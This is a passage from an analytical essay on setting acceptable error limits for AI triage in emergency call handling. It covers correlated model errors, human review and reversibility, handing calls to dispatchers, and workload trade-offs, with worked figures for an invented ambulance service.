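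An ambulance service can take little reassurance from these replies. Missing one caller's emergency does not normally help another caller, so a shared error can harm more people as well as change who is harmed. Hiring is a closer comparison when every ambulance is busy and sending one to a caller delays another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people when the number of opportunities is not fixed, and they leave medicine to future work.

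Their point about combining information is more useful, since a service could combine several models' assessments of each call. The benefit depends on how different the models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

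Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants were less suitable, but it also shows that applying to 20 firms was far from having 20 independent chances.

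Whether more variety can prevent a shared error depends on the error's cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can correct the first kind in some of the resulting models. It does little if the data contain no examples of an unusual group, because every model then lacks the same information. Relay emergencies make up one call in 5,000. If a supplier trained its models on 5,000 randomly chosen calls, there would be a 37% chance that none was a relay emergency. With 15,000 calls, the chance would fall to 5%.

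Random errors are also less harmful where people can try again. If the system has an independent 50% chance of missing a relay emergency on each call, a person who calls three times has only a 12.5% chance of getting the wrong decision every time, but someone in cardiac arrest may not be able to call again.

Monoculture can also make errors harder to discover. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling objection to it, because people who rely on a single algorithm try too few alternatives to learn where it is wrong. If one system queues relay calls and nobody follows them up, the service may never learn that they were emergencies. Having dispatchers also decide a random 1% of calls would help little, because the sample would include only about two relay emergencies a year. The service would need to sample small groups more heavily.

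### Reversibility, review and autonomy

A service can tolerate more variance when someone will correct a bad decision before it does harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working alone. Like the hazard-based targets in engineering standards, a limit on a triage system can start from the harm that the service is prepared to tolerate:

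highest acceptable miss rate = tolerated rate of uncorrected misses / share of misses that nobody corrects in time

Suppose the invented service will tolerate 20 uncorrected misses a year, or 0.1% of emergencies.

| Arrangement | Misses that nobody corrects in time | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 100% | 0.1% |
| A nurse phones back and notices 90% of misses, but too late in a fifth of those cases | 28% | 0.36% |
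| A nurse phones back and notices 90% of misses, always in time | 10% | 1% |

The hypothetical system misses 0.5% of emergencies, so it is acceptable only in the last arrangement. The last two rows differ because of reversibility. A nurse who phones back after ten minutes can upgrade the response to a broken hip but may be too late for a cardiac arrest, so the service would need a stricter limit for cardiac arrests even with the same nurse. An unnecessary ambulance is easier to correct because the service can recall it.

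The nurse's average catch rate can hide the same problem as the system's average. If relay messages confuse the nurse too, and the nurse notices only half of those misses, 50 relay emergencies a year will go uncorrected instead of 10. The nurse's task is also monotonous. If the system queued all 980,000 non-emergencies with the 100 missed emergencies, only about one call in 9,800 would be an emergency. A nurse who phoned back 40 people per shift would meet one about every 245 shifts, and could easily stop expecting them. The service should check the assumed 90% catch rate by occasionally adding staged emergencies to the queue.

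Some systems have no reviewer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that OpenAI's health service gives advice directly to the public, so triage errors can reach patients without a clinician in between. Whoever sets the limit for such a system should assume that nobody will correct its errors, unless there is evidence that users do.

Emergency services have tended to start with less critical work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals who responded favoured starting with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centres already use AI for non-emergency calls. Limiting AI to these calls reduces the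 risk only if someone has reliably separated them from the emergencies. If the AI system sorts the calls, or has to notice when a routine call becomes urgent, it still needs a strict limit on missed emergencies.

### Handing calls to a person

A system can avoid some inconsistent decisions by passing difficult calls to a dispatcher, but each call it passes on adds to the dispatchers' work. For the invented service, 1% of calls is 10,000 a year, which would take 1,000 hours at six minutes each. Handing over 5% would require about three full-time dispatchers, and more at busy times to keep callers from waiting.

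Variance between runs can help identify these calls. Suppose the service runs the system five times on each call and passes any disagreement to a dispatcher. If each run misses relay emergencies at random half the time, all five will miss only one in 32. Relay emergencies missed without warning would fall from 100 a year to about six, and dispatchers would receive about 188 of the 200. If the runs also disagreed on 2% of other calls, dispatchers would have to take about 20,000 more calls.

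The method cannot catch misses that the system repeats on every run. Requiring a flip rate of zero would therefore disable the method, because a supplier that complied by making the computation deterministic would also remove the disagreements between runs that warn the service.

When the system hands a call to a dispatcher, it also replaces its own inconsistency with the dispatcher's. This is worthwhile if dispatchers handle those calls better than the system does. The service should test this on the calls dispatchers receive, not on an ordinary sample, because experts are least consistent on difficult cases, which are the ones a cautious system will send them.

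Sending an ambulance whenever there is doubt is another way to be cautious, but it can also harm patients. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that treating patients as more urgent than they are diverts scarce resources and can worsen crowding in emergency departments. If the invented system sent crews to just 1% of non-emergencies, it would dispatch 9,800 unnecessary ambulances a year, almost half the number needed for real emergencies, and some people with real emergencies would wait longer.

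A limit on missed emergencies therefore needs to be paired with a limit on workload. Otherwise, a supplier could reach almost any miss rate by having the system decide only the easiest calls and hand the rest to dispatchers. The service could require the supplier to report the share of calls handed over, the share of ambulances sent unnecessarily, and the miss rates for the calls the system decides itself and for the whole process, including the dispatchers.
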